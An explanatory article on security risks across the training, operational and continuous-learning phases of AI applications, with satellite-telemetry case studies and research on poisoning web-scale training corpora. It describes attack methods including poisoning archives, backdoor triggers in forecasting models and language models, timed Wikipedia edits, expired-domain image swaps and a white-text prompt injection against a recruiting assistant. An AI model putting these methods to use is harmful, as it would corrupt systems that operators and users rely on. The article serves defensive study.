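# The training, operational and continuous-learning phases of an AI application, and where each exposes data to attack

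## The phases of an AI application and the data each takes in

Most AI applications today rely on machine learning. Their programmers write, or more often borrow, a learning algorithm instead of writing out rules for the task. The algorithm runs through stored examples and adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model (the model's parameters) until the outputs fit the examples well enough. The application then uses the finished model on new data, for example to look for faults in a satellite's battery, sort e-mail, or answer a question typed in English.

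An AI application learns from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change what the application later does, without touching its code. The finished model also retains traces of the examples, so someone who can only send it queries may still find out what some of them were. How hard either attack is depends greatly on when the attacker acts, because the data coming in, and the people who handle it, change over the application's life.

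Weber and Franke, both at the space company Telespazio Germany, give a convenient breakdown of these phases in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, a paper written for a March 2024 workshop on satellite security. They devised the breakdown for space missions, but nothing in it depends on a spacecraft.

### Development, training and operation

In the development phase, developers choose a base model (an existing model, often from outside, from which training will start) and write the application, including its learning algorithm. They often bring in samples of real mission data at this point, because invented numbers are a poor test of the algorithm. Weber and Franke draw this input as a dashed line, since some projects manage without it. The base model is a less visible input, because somebody trained it on their own data, which the people who download the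 model have usually never seen.

In the training phase, the learning algorithm runs on stored data and produces the model that will go into use. For a space operator, this is mostly historic mission data, from the same mission or an earlier one. A planning tool trains on old mission plans, a fault detector on old telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft sends down about its own condition), and a cloud-recognition program on old images. An application that handles natural language also needs a text corpus, a large collection of text that usually comes from outside the organisation. The operator has held the mission data itself for years, but it has to take the corpus largely on trust.

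Engineers divide the stored data further. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space-standards body, distinguishes training data, which sets the model's parameters, from validation data, used to tune settings such as the number of layers in a neural network, and test data, kept apart to measure the result. This separation helps catch a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it is much weaker protection against tampering. If all the data comes from one archive, and somebody corrupted that archive before the engineers divided it, the test data may contain the same false records as the training data, and the model will score well for agreeing with them.

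In the operational phase, the application runs the model on production data, which for a space operator is data from the current mission, and produces a prediction or a recommendation. On the European Space Agency's FSSCat mission, a chip called φ-sat-1 identifies images that show mostly cloud, so that the satellite does not waste its radio link on them. A second dashed line on the map, from current mission data back to training, represents continuous learning, in which data from operation continues to change the model after release.

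In symbols, let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the base model, $D$ the training data and $A$ the learning algorithm. Training produces new parameters,

$$\theta = A(\theta_0, D),$$

and operation turns each piece of production data $x$ into an output $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $f_\theta$ is the model with those parameters. As long as $\theta$ stays fixed, a bad $x$ spoils one $y$. Continuous learning adds a further step,

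$$\theta_{k+1} = A(\theta_k, X_k),$$

where $X_k$ is the production data collected since the last update (real systems usually mix some older data back in). Now a bad $x$ can affect every output that comes after the update.

### One reading, from spacecraft to archive

The path that data takes back into training is easier to see with a single measurement, as in the following hypothetical but ordinary case.

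At 14:05 a sensor on a satellite's battery measures 31.2 °C. Onboard software adds a time stamp, stores the value, and transmits it when the satellite next passes over a ground station. The station forwards the signal to a control centre, where a program turns the raw bits back into a temperature. A fault detector compares this value and the readings of the past few hours with the pattern it learned in training. At this point the reading is production data. The detector raises no alarm, the operator on shift does nothing, and the reading goes into the archive as part of a normal day.

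Eleven months later, the detector starts raising false alarms because the battery has aged and runs slightly warmer. The engineers retrain the model on the past year of telemetry. The value from 14:05 is now training data and helps determine what the new model classifies as normal.

If the reading was false, because the sensor was failing or somebody near the ground station had transmitted a counterfeit signal, the immediate damage is one wrong judgement, which a second sensor or an alert operator might correct. After retraining, the false value is part of the standard against which the detector judges later readings. One value in a year of telemetry will hardly change that standard, so an attacker would need many false values or well-chosen ones. But storing the data also gives the attacker more opportunities. Falsifying the reading on the day required interfering with the sensor, the radio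 link or the control centre's software, while for the following eleven months write access to the archive was enough. Weber and Franke think a compromised insider is the most likely person to use that access.

This operator did not use continuous learning. Its detector stayed fixed for eleven months, but production data still reached the next model through the archive. This is normal in the space sector, where training data usually consists of older data from the same or a prior mission, and so was once production data. Continuous learning shortens this existing route from production to training.

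The ageing battery is an example of drift, a gradual change in the data that makes an older model less accurate. The NSA and other American and allied security agencies treat drift as a security problem in their joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025). A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), distinguishes poisoning, which is deliberate, from drift, which may occur naturally as equipment or surroundings change. The distinction is clear but hard to apply, because telemetry does not show intent. A slow rise in battery temperature looks much the same whether the battery is wearing out or somebody is feeding in slightly warmer values every week. If an operator rejects every change in the data, the detector will become less accurate as the battery ages.

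### How soon production data changes the model

ECSS distinguishes offline learning, in which the model is frozen when development ends, from online learning, in which data acquired during operation can update its parameters. The distinction is useful but does not cover how quickly updates happen, which determines how much checking is possible.

With immediate online updates, each new item changes the model's parameters as soon as it arrives, so nobody can review it first. One example is a spam filter that adjusts itself every time a user clicks "not spam". By the time anyone notices a fault, the model has already changed, and the remedy is to restore a saved version, called a checkpoint.

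In frequent batch retraining, the operator collects production data for some hours or days, trains on the whole batch and then releases a new model. As worded, ECSS's definition of online learning still covers this, even though the model's parameters do not change between releases. The pause between collection and release lets the operator filter the batch and test the new model against the old one. If the pause is only a few hours, software has to do most of the filtering and testing.

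An organisation that retrains once a year is repeating the training phase. It has time for people to examine the data and run a proper acceptance test, but there is a year's worth of data to examine, and false records from months earlier are hard to find in it.

Continuous learning includes both immediate updates and frequent batch updates. It differs from occasional retraining in degree, and operators can choose how often to update. Weber and Franke, for example, advise against unsupervised continuous learning in operational systems. They recommend collecting the data and training on it under control, which is known as gated retraining.

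People use "continual learning" and "continuous learning" interchangeably, but in machine-learning research "continual learning" refers to a narrower technical problem. A neural network that has learned one task and then trains on a second tends to lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual-learning methods try to prevent that loss when a model learns tasks in sequence. A laboratory can study them using fixed public data sets and no users. A company that retrains its product every night on all the data it has ever collected may never encounter forgetting, yet still be exposed to attack through whatever its users submit. Good results in continual learning are therefore not evidence that a model can safely learn from live data.

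### Other ways to divide the life cycle

Published guides divide the lifecycle differently. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. The *AI system lifecycle* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has three: "discover" (everything from design to evaluation), operation and retirement. The European standard for AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

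None of these gives continuous learning a phase of its own. In RAND's diagram the stages run from left to right, and the only loops are within development, between pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks on predictive systems into only two stages, training and deployment. Its glossary has no entry for continuous, continual or online learning. Weber and Franke do cover poisoned production data, but as a risk of the operational phase.

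The official literature does address retraining. The catalogue description of ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) lists planned retraining, as a way to manage drift, and continuous validation among the standard's topics. ECSS uses online versus offline learning as one of six axes for classifying AI deployments. RAND wants controls on the origin of data in all four of its stages. The practical problem with having no separate phase is probably unclear responsibility, because the team that runs a service may check incoming data for its effect on today's output and have no reason to think of it as training data.

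Some schemes also cover what happens to data after the application is retired. An international standard on the data life cycle, ISO/IEC (2024), treats decommissioning data as a separate stage from decommissioning the system. The data can be deleted, archived or repurposed, and repurposed telemetry may well become training data for the next mission.

### The basic attacks, and where each one enters

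Security specialists sort harm into three categories. Confidentiality means only authorized people can access the data or the model. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data, the model or the outputs. Availability means the system works when its users need it. For the battery detector, a breach of confidentiality would be a competitor learning about past failures from the archive, and a breach of integrity would be an alarm that stays silent while the battery overheats. The detector would lose availability if junk data degraded it until its operators switched it off. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three categories for AI systems, but they call confidentiality "privacy" and include only deliberate interference, not accidental bugs.

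**Poisoning** is the corruption of data that a model learns from, so that the model learns what the attacker wants. For example, an attacker who relabels malicious programs as harmless in a virus scanner's training set may cause the scanner to let such programs through. An attacker can also alter a model's parameters directly, for instance in a base model that others will download. Weber and Franke call this algorithm poisoning and assign it to the development phase, while NIST calls it model poisoning.

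A **backdoor** is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known case in which a traffic-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. The model behaves normally without the square, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to detect the backdoor.

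In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input during operation, without changing the model, so that the output is wrong. In an example that Smith and Ingram also show, noise too faint for a person to see makes a model label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

**Data extraction** recovers training data by querying a model. A 2015 attack reconstructed recognisable pictures of people's faces from a face-recognition system. Weber and Franke use "data extraction" and "model inversion" as synonyms, whereas NIST uses "training data extraction" for generative models and "data reconstruction" for other models.

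In **membership inference**, an attacker tries only to find out whether a given record was in the training data. For example, an attacker who already has a patient's record might submit it to a model that a clinic trained on its own patients' records. If the model answers with unusually high confidence, this suggests that the record was in the training data and that the patient therefore attended the clinic.

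In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant adds a line of white text on a white page telling the recruiter's AI assistant to recommend the candidate. The applicant doesn't need an account on the recruiter's system.

| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | Phase in which the access happens | What it damages |
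|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Stored training data, or production data that will go back into training | Training; operation if there is a path back | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Training data, and later an input with the trigger | Training and operation | Integrity |
| Evasion | Production data | Operation | Integrity |
| Data extraction | The model, through queries | Operation | Confidentiality |
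| Membership inference | The model, through queries, plus a candidate record | Operation | Confidentiality |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, web page or message that the model reads | Operation | Any of the three |

Two of these attacks expose training data without the attacker accessing the operator's storage. ECSS therefore concludes that access to a model deserves as much care as access to the raw data.

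Continuous learning changes the backdoor row most. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data (control of the source code can also be enough). With a fixed model, the attacker usually has to break in twice, perhaps months apart, first to get poisoned examples into an archive and then to present the trigger. When production data flows back into training, a single user account may in principle be enough for both. The attacker sends poisoned inputs, waits for the update, and then sends the trigger through the same channel.

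## Historic mission data in development and training: the case of satellite operators

An operator that keeps its model fixed between releases still has to protect the archive it trains on and the copies its developers work with. Weber and Franke sort space applications into six categories: planning, telemetry, reports, assistants, search and images. The six risks they list, given below, apply to every category because all of them learn from historic mission data. The battery-temperature detector from the example above, a telemetry application, is a good test of their list.

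| Risk, with Weber and Franke's code | What it would mean for the battery detector | Sources they name | Controls they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak during development (RC03) | Telemetry escapes from a developer's laptop or a test server | Compromised insiders, human error | Less critical test data, encryption, usage limits |
| Algorithm poisoning (RI09) | Someone has altered the base model | Hackers, states, competitors, insiders, human error | Reviews of reused code and models, a record of every component's origin |
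| Biased data (RI01) | The archive holds too few readings from an ageing battery | Human error, insiders, environmental factors | Access limits, hashes |
| Poisoned data (RI02) | False readings widen the range that counts as normal | Compromised insiders | Access limits, hashes |
| Data in the wrong format (RA02) | The training program cannot read the old telemetry | Human error, insiders | Storage guidelines, monthly audits |
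| Deleted data (RA03) | A year of telemetry is missing | Human error, insiders, environmental factors | Backups in two places |

### Real telemetry on developers' machines

A development team may need a large amount of real mission data. In *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space*, ESA and Telespazio describe a detector that searches mission records for signs of cyberattack (Roberts, Franke and colleagues, 2025). To train it, the team collected telemetry, transmitted commands, command schedules, orbit information and system logs from an operational ESA mission. Anyone who obtained this data could learn which commands the operator sends, when it sends them and how the spacecraft responds. In their earlier risk analysis, Weber and Franke worry most about records of past incidents, which may point to weaknesses that still exist.

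The ESA project illustrates exposure rather than an actual leak, but a leak from developers' machines has been documented in general software. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the public index from which Python programmers install software. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the installation program gave the public index priority, so developers who wanted the genuine component got the counterfeit. Smith and Ingram recount that the counterfeit sent the attackers user names, network addresses, system files and the contents of the user's home folder. If a developer kept a month of telemetry in that folder, installing an update could have sent it to the attackers.

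Weber and Franke mainly recommend developing on the same kind of data from a less critical mission, and encrypting and restricting any critical data the team can't do without. Data from another mission works well for testing whether the program runs, but it's less useful for estimating how many false alarms the detector will raise, since the other spacecraft has different batteries and a different orbit.

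Simulated data is a possible alternative to historic mission data. Roberts and colleagues needed examples of attacks and could not assume that their real records contained any, so they connected the mission's own control software to a spacecraft simulator and attacked that system. They found no significant difference between simulated and operational log messages, but had not yet compared telemetry. The simulation still used real planning and orbit files from the mission, so it reduced the amount of sensitive data in development but did not eliminate it.

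### Base models from outside

The same project used a small public language model, downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to convert log messages into numbers. Weber and Franke name more possible attackers for this kind of dependency than for any other, because an attacker can tamper with a public base model without any contact with the operator. Algorithm poisoning also includes changes to the finished model after training.

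Smith and Ingram report a related attack that has happened repeatedly. In early 2024 researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, and others were still turning up in early 2025. The attackers exploited Pickle, a Python file format that can run program code when someone opens the file. The files carried malware, but the parameters inside may have been sound. Smith and Ingram cite academic work for attacks that alter the parameters themselves. The malware still matters to a satellite operator, because a developer who loads such a file may give the attacker control of the computer that holds the mission data.

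They recommend checking a model's digital signature or checksum, loading it in a safe mode that refuses to run embedded code, and testing it first on an isolated machine. Safe modes don't always block embedded code. Keras, another machine-learning library, introduced one after version 2.12 but still opens older model files without it, so an attacker can supply a file marked as old. A checksum shows only that the file is the one its publisher released, so it will still match if the publisher trained a backdoor into the model.

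Weber and Franke add a software bill of materials, a list of every component in an application and where it came from. Once somebody has discovered a bad component, the operator can use the list to look up which systems contain it. A list of names alone would have been little help against torchtriton, whose name was correct. Weber and Franke also want developers to check whether a base model's parameters are plausible. This might expose crude damage, but a forecasting model of the kind ESA's operations centre is considering can have 12.7 million parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with an unusual input.

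Someone can also sabotage training while leaving both the base model and the data alone. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, trained a navigation program on landing-sensor data from a Blue Origin suborbital flight and ran it in a simulation of NASA flight software. The program learned in small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x_t, y_t),$$

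where $J$ measures the error on one example and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Their malware raised $\eta$ to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. The mean squared error, close to zero at a rate of 0.001, rose to as much as $8.8 \times 10^{25}$.

They call this poisoning, but no training record changed, so checking the data would have found nothing. The attack was also very crude. A model with errors that large would fail any acceptance test, if someone ran one between retraining and use.

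### What can be wrong with the archive

An archive can mislead a detector even without an attacker. Weber and Franke's examples of bias include a failing sensor, an honest employee who takes a shortcut when collecting data, and a data provider with a reason to make its performance figures look good. An archive that covers only a battery's early years is also biased. Weber and Franke list hashes among the controls for bias, but a hash can't help in this case because the records are exactly as the spacecraft sent them.

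Existing data can also be unusable. Roberts and colleagues received live telemetry in one format, but the recordings that the satellite made between ground contacts arrived as raw binary data. They had to replay those recordings through a copy of the mission control system to extract anything useful. They also could not get the control system's logs for the same period as the other data, so they planned one set of models for the logs and another for everything else. Both sets would probably miss an attack that is visible only when a log entry is compared with telemetry from the same minute.

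Weber and Franke recommend routine, sensible precautions: written rules for storage, monthly audits of newly stored data, and backups in at least two places. Engineers can also compare a backup made before an attack with the current archive, but a backup made afterwards will contain the false readings.

### Why insiders

Weber and Franke name only one likely source of deliberately poisoned mission data: a compromised insider, meaning an employee who cooperates with outside attackers for money. They argue that an outsider could in principle break into the archive and change it, but that recruiting someone who already has access is probably easier. An insider would also know what believable telemetry looks like and when the next training run is due. Thummala and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about attacks that require full knowledge of a model.

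This judgement is about incentives and isn't based on a count of incidents. It looks too narrow for telemetry, which reaches the archive from outside, over a radio link and through several computers. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, describe the poisoning of telemetry models as one of the main real threats they identified with engineers at ESA's operations centre. They list spoofed signals and interception in transit as well as manipulation of data on servers.

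MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, also lists simulated scenes and test data among the places where poisoning may occur. In the last step it describes, the operator packages the poisoned model and sends it to the spacecraft as a routine update, so the attacker needs no access to the satellite at that point.

### How a hundred false readings move an alarm

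Suppose the simplest possible battery detector has an archive of 10,000 temperature readings, with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 2 °C. It raises an alarm at the mean plus three standard deviations, which is $20 + 3 \times 2 = 26$ °C. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 14 in 10,000 normal readings will exceed that threshold.

An insider now adds 100 false readings of 40 °C. The mean hardly moves, from 20 to 20.2. The spread grows a lot, because each false reading lies so far out. With $p = 100/10{,}100$ as the false share, the new variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

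$$\sigma^2 = (1-p)\cdot 2^2 + p(1-p)\cdot(40-20)^2 \approx 3.96 + 3.92 = 7.88,$$

so the standard deviation becomes 2.81 and the alarm moves to $20.2 + 3 \times 2.81 \approx 28.6$ °C. A battery at 28 °C, which would have set off the old alarm, now passes as normal. The insider needed one false reading for every hundred genuine ones.

Readings of 40 °C would be obvious to anyone who plotted the data. A more careful attacker could add readings of exactly 26 °C, none of which looks strange by itself. Moving the alarm to 28.6 °C would then take about 1,220 readings, roughly twelve times as many as at 40 °C. This is a good reason to limit how many records each person can write, as well as who can write them. Weber and Franke's access control follows the need-to-know principle, but the employee most likely to poison the archive may well need access to it for their job.

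Their second control is a hash of the data, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator stores the hashes where the people who handle the data cannot reach them, and checks the data against them before each training run. If the insider added the 100 readings after hashing, the check fails and training stops. But the check won't detect false readings that came in through the ordinary telemetry system before the operator hashed the file.

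Converting an archive to a new format, as Roberts and colleagues did, also makes tampering harder to detect, because the old hashes no longer match the new files and whoever ran the conversion could have changed the data. To check for this, the operator would have to keep the hashed originals and have a second person repeat the conversion.

A less sensitive formula for the alarm threshold also helps. If the engineers replace the mean with the median and estimate the spread from the middle half of the readings, the 100 readings of 40 °C move the threshold only to about 26.1 °C. The 1,220 readings of 26 °C still move it to about 27.3 °C, because robust statistics are much less effective against many moderate values than against a few extreme ones.

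### TRIM: dropping the points that fit worst

Weber and Franke mention one method for cleaning the data itself, TRIM. They recommend it for regression (predicting a number from other numbers) when an operator trains on collected production data. It applies equally to an old archive. Jagielski and colleagues introduced TRIM in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018).

Suppose an attacker has added $p$ false points to $n$ genuine ones. TRIM looks for the model and the set of $n$ points that fit each other best:

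$$\min_{\theta,\, I}\; L(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{subject to } |I| = n,$$

where $I$ is the set of points it keeps and $L$ is the model's error on them. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates. It fits a model to $n$ points chosen at random, measures how far every point in the whole collection lies from that model's prediction, keeps the $n$ closest, and fits again. It stops when the error no longer changes. Some false points may survive, but only ones close to the genuine data, which do less damage. The method assumes that genuine points are in the majority.

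TRIM's weakness is that the defender must set $n$, the number of points to keep, without knowing how many are false. The battery archive illustrates the effect of a wrong guess, if the model is reduced to a single average temperature. If the engineers guess 100 false readings, TRIM removes exactly the ones at 40 °C and the alarm threshold returns to 26 °C. If they guess 50, half the false readings stay and the threshold ends up near 27.4 °C. If they guess 500, TRIM also discards 400 genuine readings from the two extremes. The remaining readings vary less than the battery's temperature really does, so the threshold falls to about 25.3 °C and normal readings set off the alarm nearly three times as often as before.

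Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found the same pattern in real datasets. They poisoned 4 per cent of the data in three datasets and ran TRIM with guesses of the poisoned share from 0 to 10 per cent. The models were less accurate when the guess was above or below the true share. They object that the original evaluation of TRIM assumed the true share was known, and propose an extension that searches for it.

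They also measured the effect of a small amount of poisoned data when nobody removes it. Their data came from patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too much and too little. Fifty-nine contributors supplied the data, an average of 1.7 per cent each. The attacker in the experiment had only a smaller, similar dataset and did not know which model the victim would use. The attacker took records of patients whose correct dose was near one end of the allowed range and changed the dose to the other end.

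Adding 2 per cent of such records raised the median error across seven types of model by 29 per cent, and the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by about a fifth. The error of one of the seven, Huber regression, which gives less weight to outlying points, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. That is encouraging, but Jagielski and colleagues warn that attackers can defeat such methods with false points that resemble the genuine data.

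### A hidden trigger in real telemetry

All of these attacks make a model generally worse, whereas a backdoor leaves it appearing to work normally. The best test of backdoors on spacecraft data comes from a competition ESA ran in 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, took 14 years of telemetry from a real ESA mission, reduced to three measurements every ten minutes. They trained a clean model to forecast the next 400 values from the previous 400, with each span covering a little under three days. The model was an N-HiTS, a type that is a candidate for operational use at ESA.

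They then made 45 poisoned versions. For each one they designed a trigger, a pattern 75 values (twelve and a half hours) long, and added it at regular intervals to one thirtieth of the data. They continued training the clean model on this poisoned part together with an equal amount of clean data, so that it would not forget its normal behaviour. If $X$ is ordinary telemetry, $T$ the trigger, $f_c$ the clean model and $f_p$ the poisoned one, the result was

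$$f_p(X) \approx f_c(X), \qquad f_p(X+T) \approx f_c(X) + T.$$

The two models forecast nearly the same values unless the trigger appears, in which case the poisoned model predicts that the pattern will happen again. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose the telemetry pattern of a particular manoeuvre as the trigger. In the worst case, they think, the false forecasts could repeatedly put the spacecraft into safe mode, its minimal emergency state.

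The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker. The organisers decided when to stop training, mostly as soon as the trigger worked, and discarded triggers that the model did not learn properly. An attacker who can only write to an archive can do neither. Still, the poisoned data covers less than six months of a 14-year record, and TRIM might well miss it, because TRIM removes points that fit badly and a large neural network can learn to fit a regular trigger well. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that nonlinear models can fit both false and genuine data if the two do not contradict each other.

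The competition tested whether an auditor who has the model but not the poisoned data could reconstruct the trigger. An operator that buys a model from a subcontractor could realistically be in this position. Of 217 teams, only half did better than submitting a blank pattern, which scored an average error of 17 per cent of the trigger's range. The winner reduced the error to 4.4 per cent, mainly by trying simple shapes such as steps and waves and refining those the model reproduced. So the audit is possible, but the teams knew the trigger's length, knew that the model would reproduce it, and had the clean model for comparison. An operator may have none of these advantages. It would also have to decide whether a reconstructed pattern is an attack, because a new sequence of legitimate commands can leave the same kind of trace.

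### Ranking the risks

Weber and Franke don't say which of their risks is worst. Two years later, at the same workshop, Shigol, Peled and colleagues scored a similar list in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*. The list covers attacks on five uses of machine learning taken from published studies: avoiding radio jamming, shaping the beams of a communications satellite, allocating frequencies, spotting interference in network traffic, and detecting faults in telemetry. The score combines how feasible an attack is, what access it needs, how often it has worked in published experiments, and how much it would harm the mission.

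The most common attack was a form of targeted model poisoning in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions. It was among the five highest-scoring attacks in four of the five uses, with an average score of 8.42. An evasion attack came next, in two uses, with an average of 7.99. Attacks on privacy, such as reconstructing training data, ranked below attacks on integrity. For telemetry fault detection, the averages were 7.23 for integrity, 6.36 for privacy and 6.26 for availability. Shigol and colleagues single out anti-jamming and telemetry as especially vulnerable, even though those two uses have the lowest integrity scores of the five.

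The numbers depend on weights that Shigol and colleagues chose and describe as heuristic. A model on the ground gets 0.7 for accessibility and one in the satellite's core systems gets 0.1, while a private or research operator gets 0.8 and a government 0.2. Shigol and colleagues tried other weights and found that poisoning and other attacks on integrity still ranked highest. However, the alternatives they describe vary the weight for the satellite's orbit. That weight presumably applies to every attack on the same satellite, so changing it would do little to change their ranking.

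Neither they nor Weber and Franke attacked a real system, so their shared view that integrity deserves the most attention is informed opinion. The 8.42 figure is useful for comparing attacks within the same exercise, but it doesn't measure how likely someone is to poison an operator's archive.

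## Text corpora: poisoning language models through public web pages

An attacker may need only a web page to get something into a text corpus, whereas poisoning a satellite operator's archive usually takes an insider, a counterfeit signal or a break-in. The people who train models on the corpus have read almost none of it. Language models typically train on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

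### How a web page becomes training data

Developers of language models usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archive holds more than 300 billion web pages and grows by three to five billion a month. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, saves the code of each page it visits. Developers download these copies, extract the readable text, and remove pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly on an automatic quality test. They train on what remains, usually together with other sources such as Wikipedia.

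An outsider can add text to a training corpus by running a website, editing a wiki or commenting on somebody else's page. The text only has to be online when the crawler visits.

By contrast, publishers of large collections of captioned pictures, which developers use to train image models, often release only a list of web addresses with captions because of size and copyright. Each user then downloads the pictures. Whoever controls an address can change the picture at that address, even though the list never changes.

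### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how an attacker could exploit both arrangements. The picture lists are vulnerable because web domains are rented. When an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and serve new pictures from the old addresses. In each of the ten datasets they examined, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures for $60 a year or less. That is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million. Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed.

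Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each list and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and left the captions unchanged. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

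The second attack by Carlini and colleagues targets Wikipedia's text. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely reach a training set. But developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and the snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

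They estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and a median of 8.2 per cent in other languages. They based these figures on the timing of past edits and made no edits themselves. They concede that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably stop an attacker from poisoning that many articles.

They propose protecting the picture lists with hashes, which also protect mission archives. The publisher records a hash of every picture when compiling the list, and the download program discards any picture that no longer matches. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But the match also fails if a website merely resizes or recompresses a picture. Of 3.3 million pictures in a list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded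 more than 60 per cent of the surviving pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Some hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

For Wikipedia, they suggest copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot by a day and applying the volunteers' corrections before release. Increasing the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

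Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl. Web pages change constantly for legitimate reasons, there is no trusted original to compare them with, and nobody reviews the edits. Hashing the finished crawl wouldn't help either, because the poison would already be on the page when the crawler arrived.

### How much survives the filters

A poisoned page in the crawl may still never reach the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They took about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. In their saved copies they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, and then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering programs behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. Text extraction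 kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed all the filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

So about one attempt in 750 would succeed on pages picked at random, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters rejected low-quality pages regardless of who had written the comments, and did little to stop the poison itself. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between this rate and the rate for poisoned pages.

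The estimate may be too high, because many sites with visible comment sections have moderators or block automated posting. The big AI companies also run their own crawlers and filters, which may be stricter. Graf and colleagues tested advertisements as another way to poison the data and ruled them out, because an advertisement loads through a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

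### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers mostly measured poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. On that measure, large models looked fairly safe, because 0.1 per cent of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether an attacker needs that many poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random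 positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each configuration three times, which made 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to train a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

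They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was by then noticeably degraded.

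The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made no visible difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data for the smallest and the largest model, that is

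$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\%, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

### Count or percentage?

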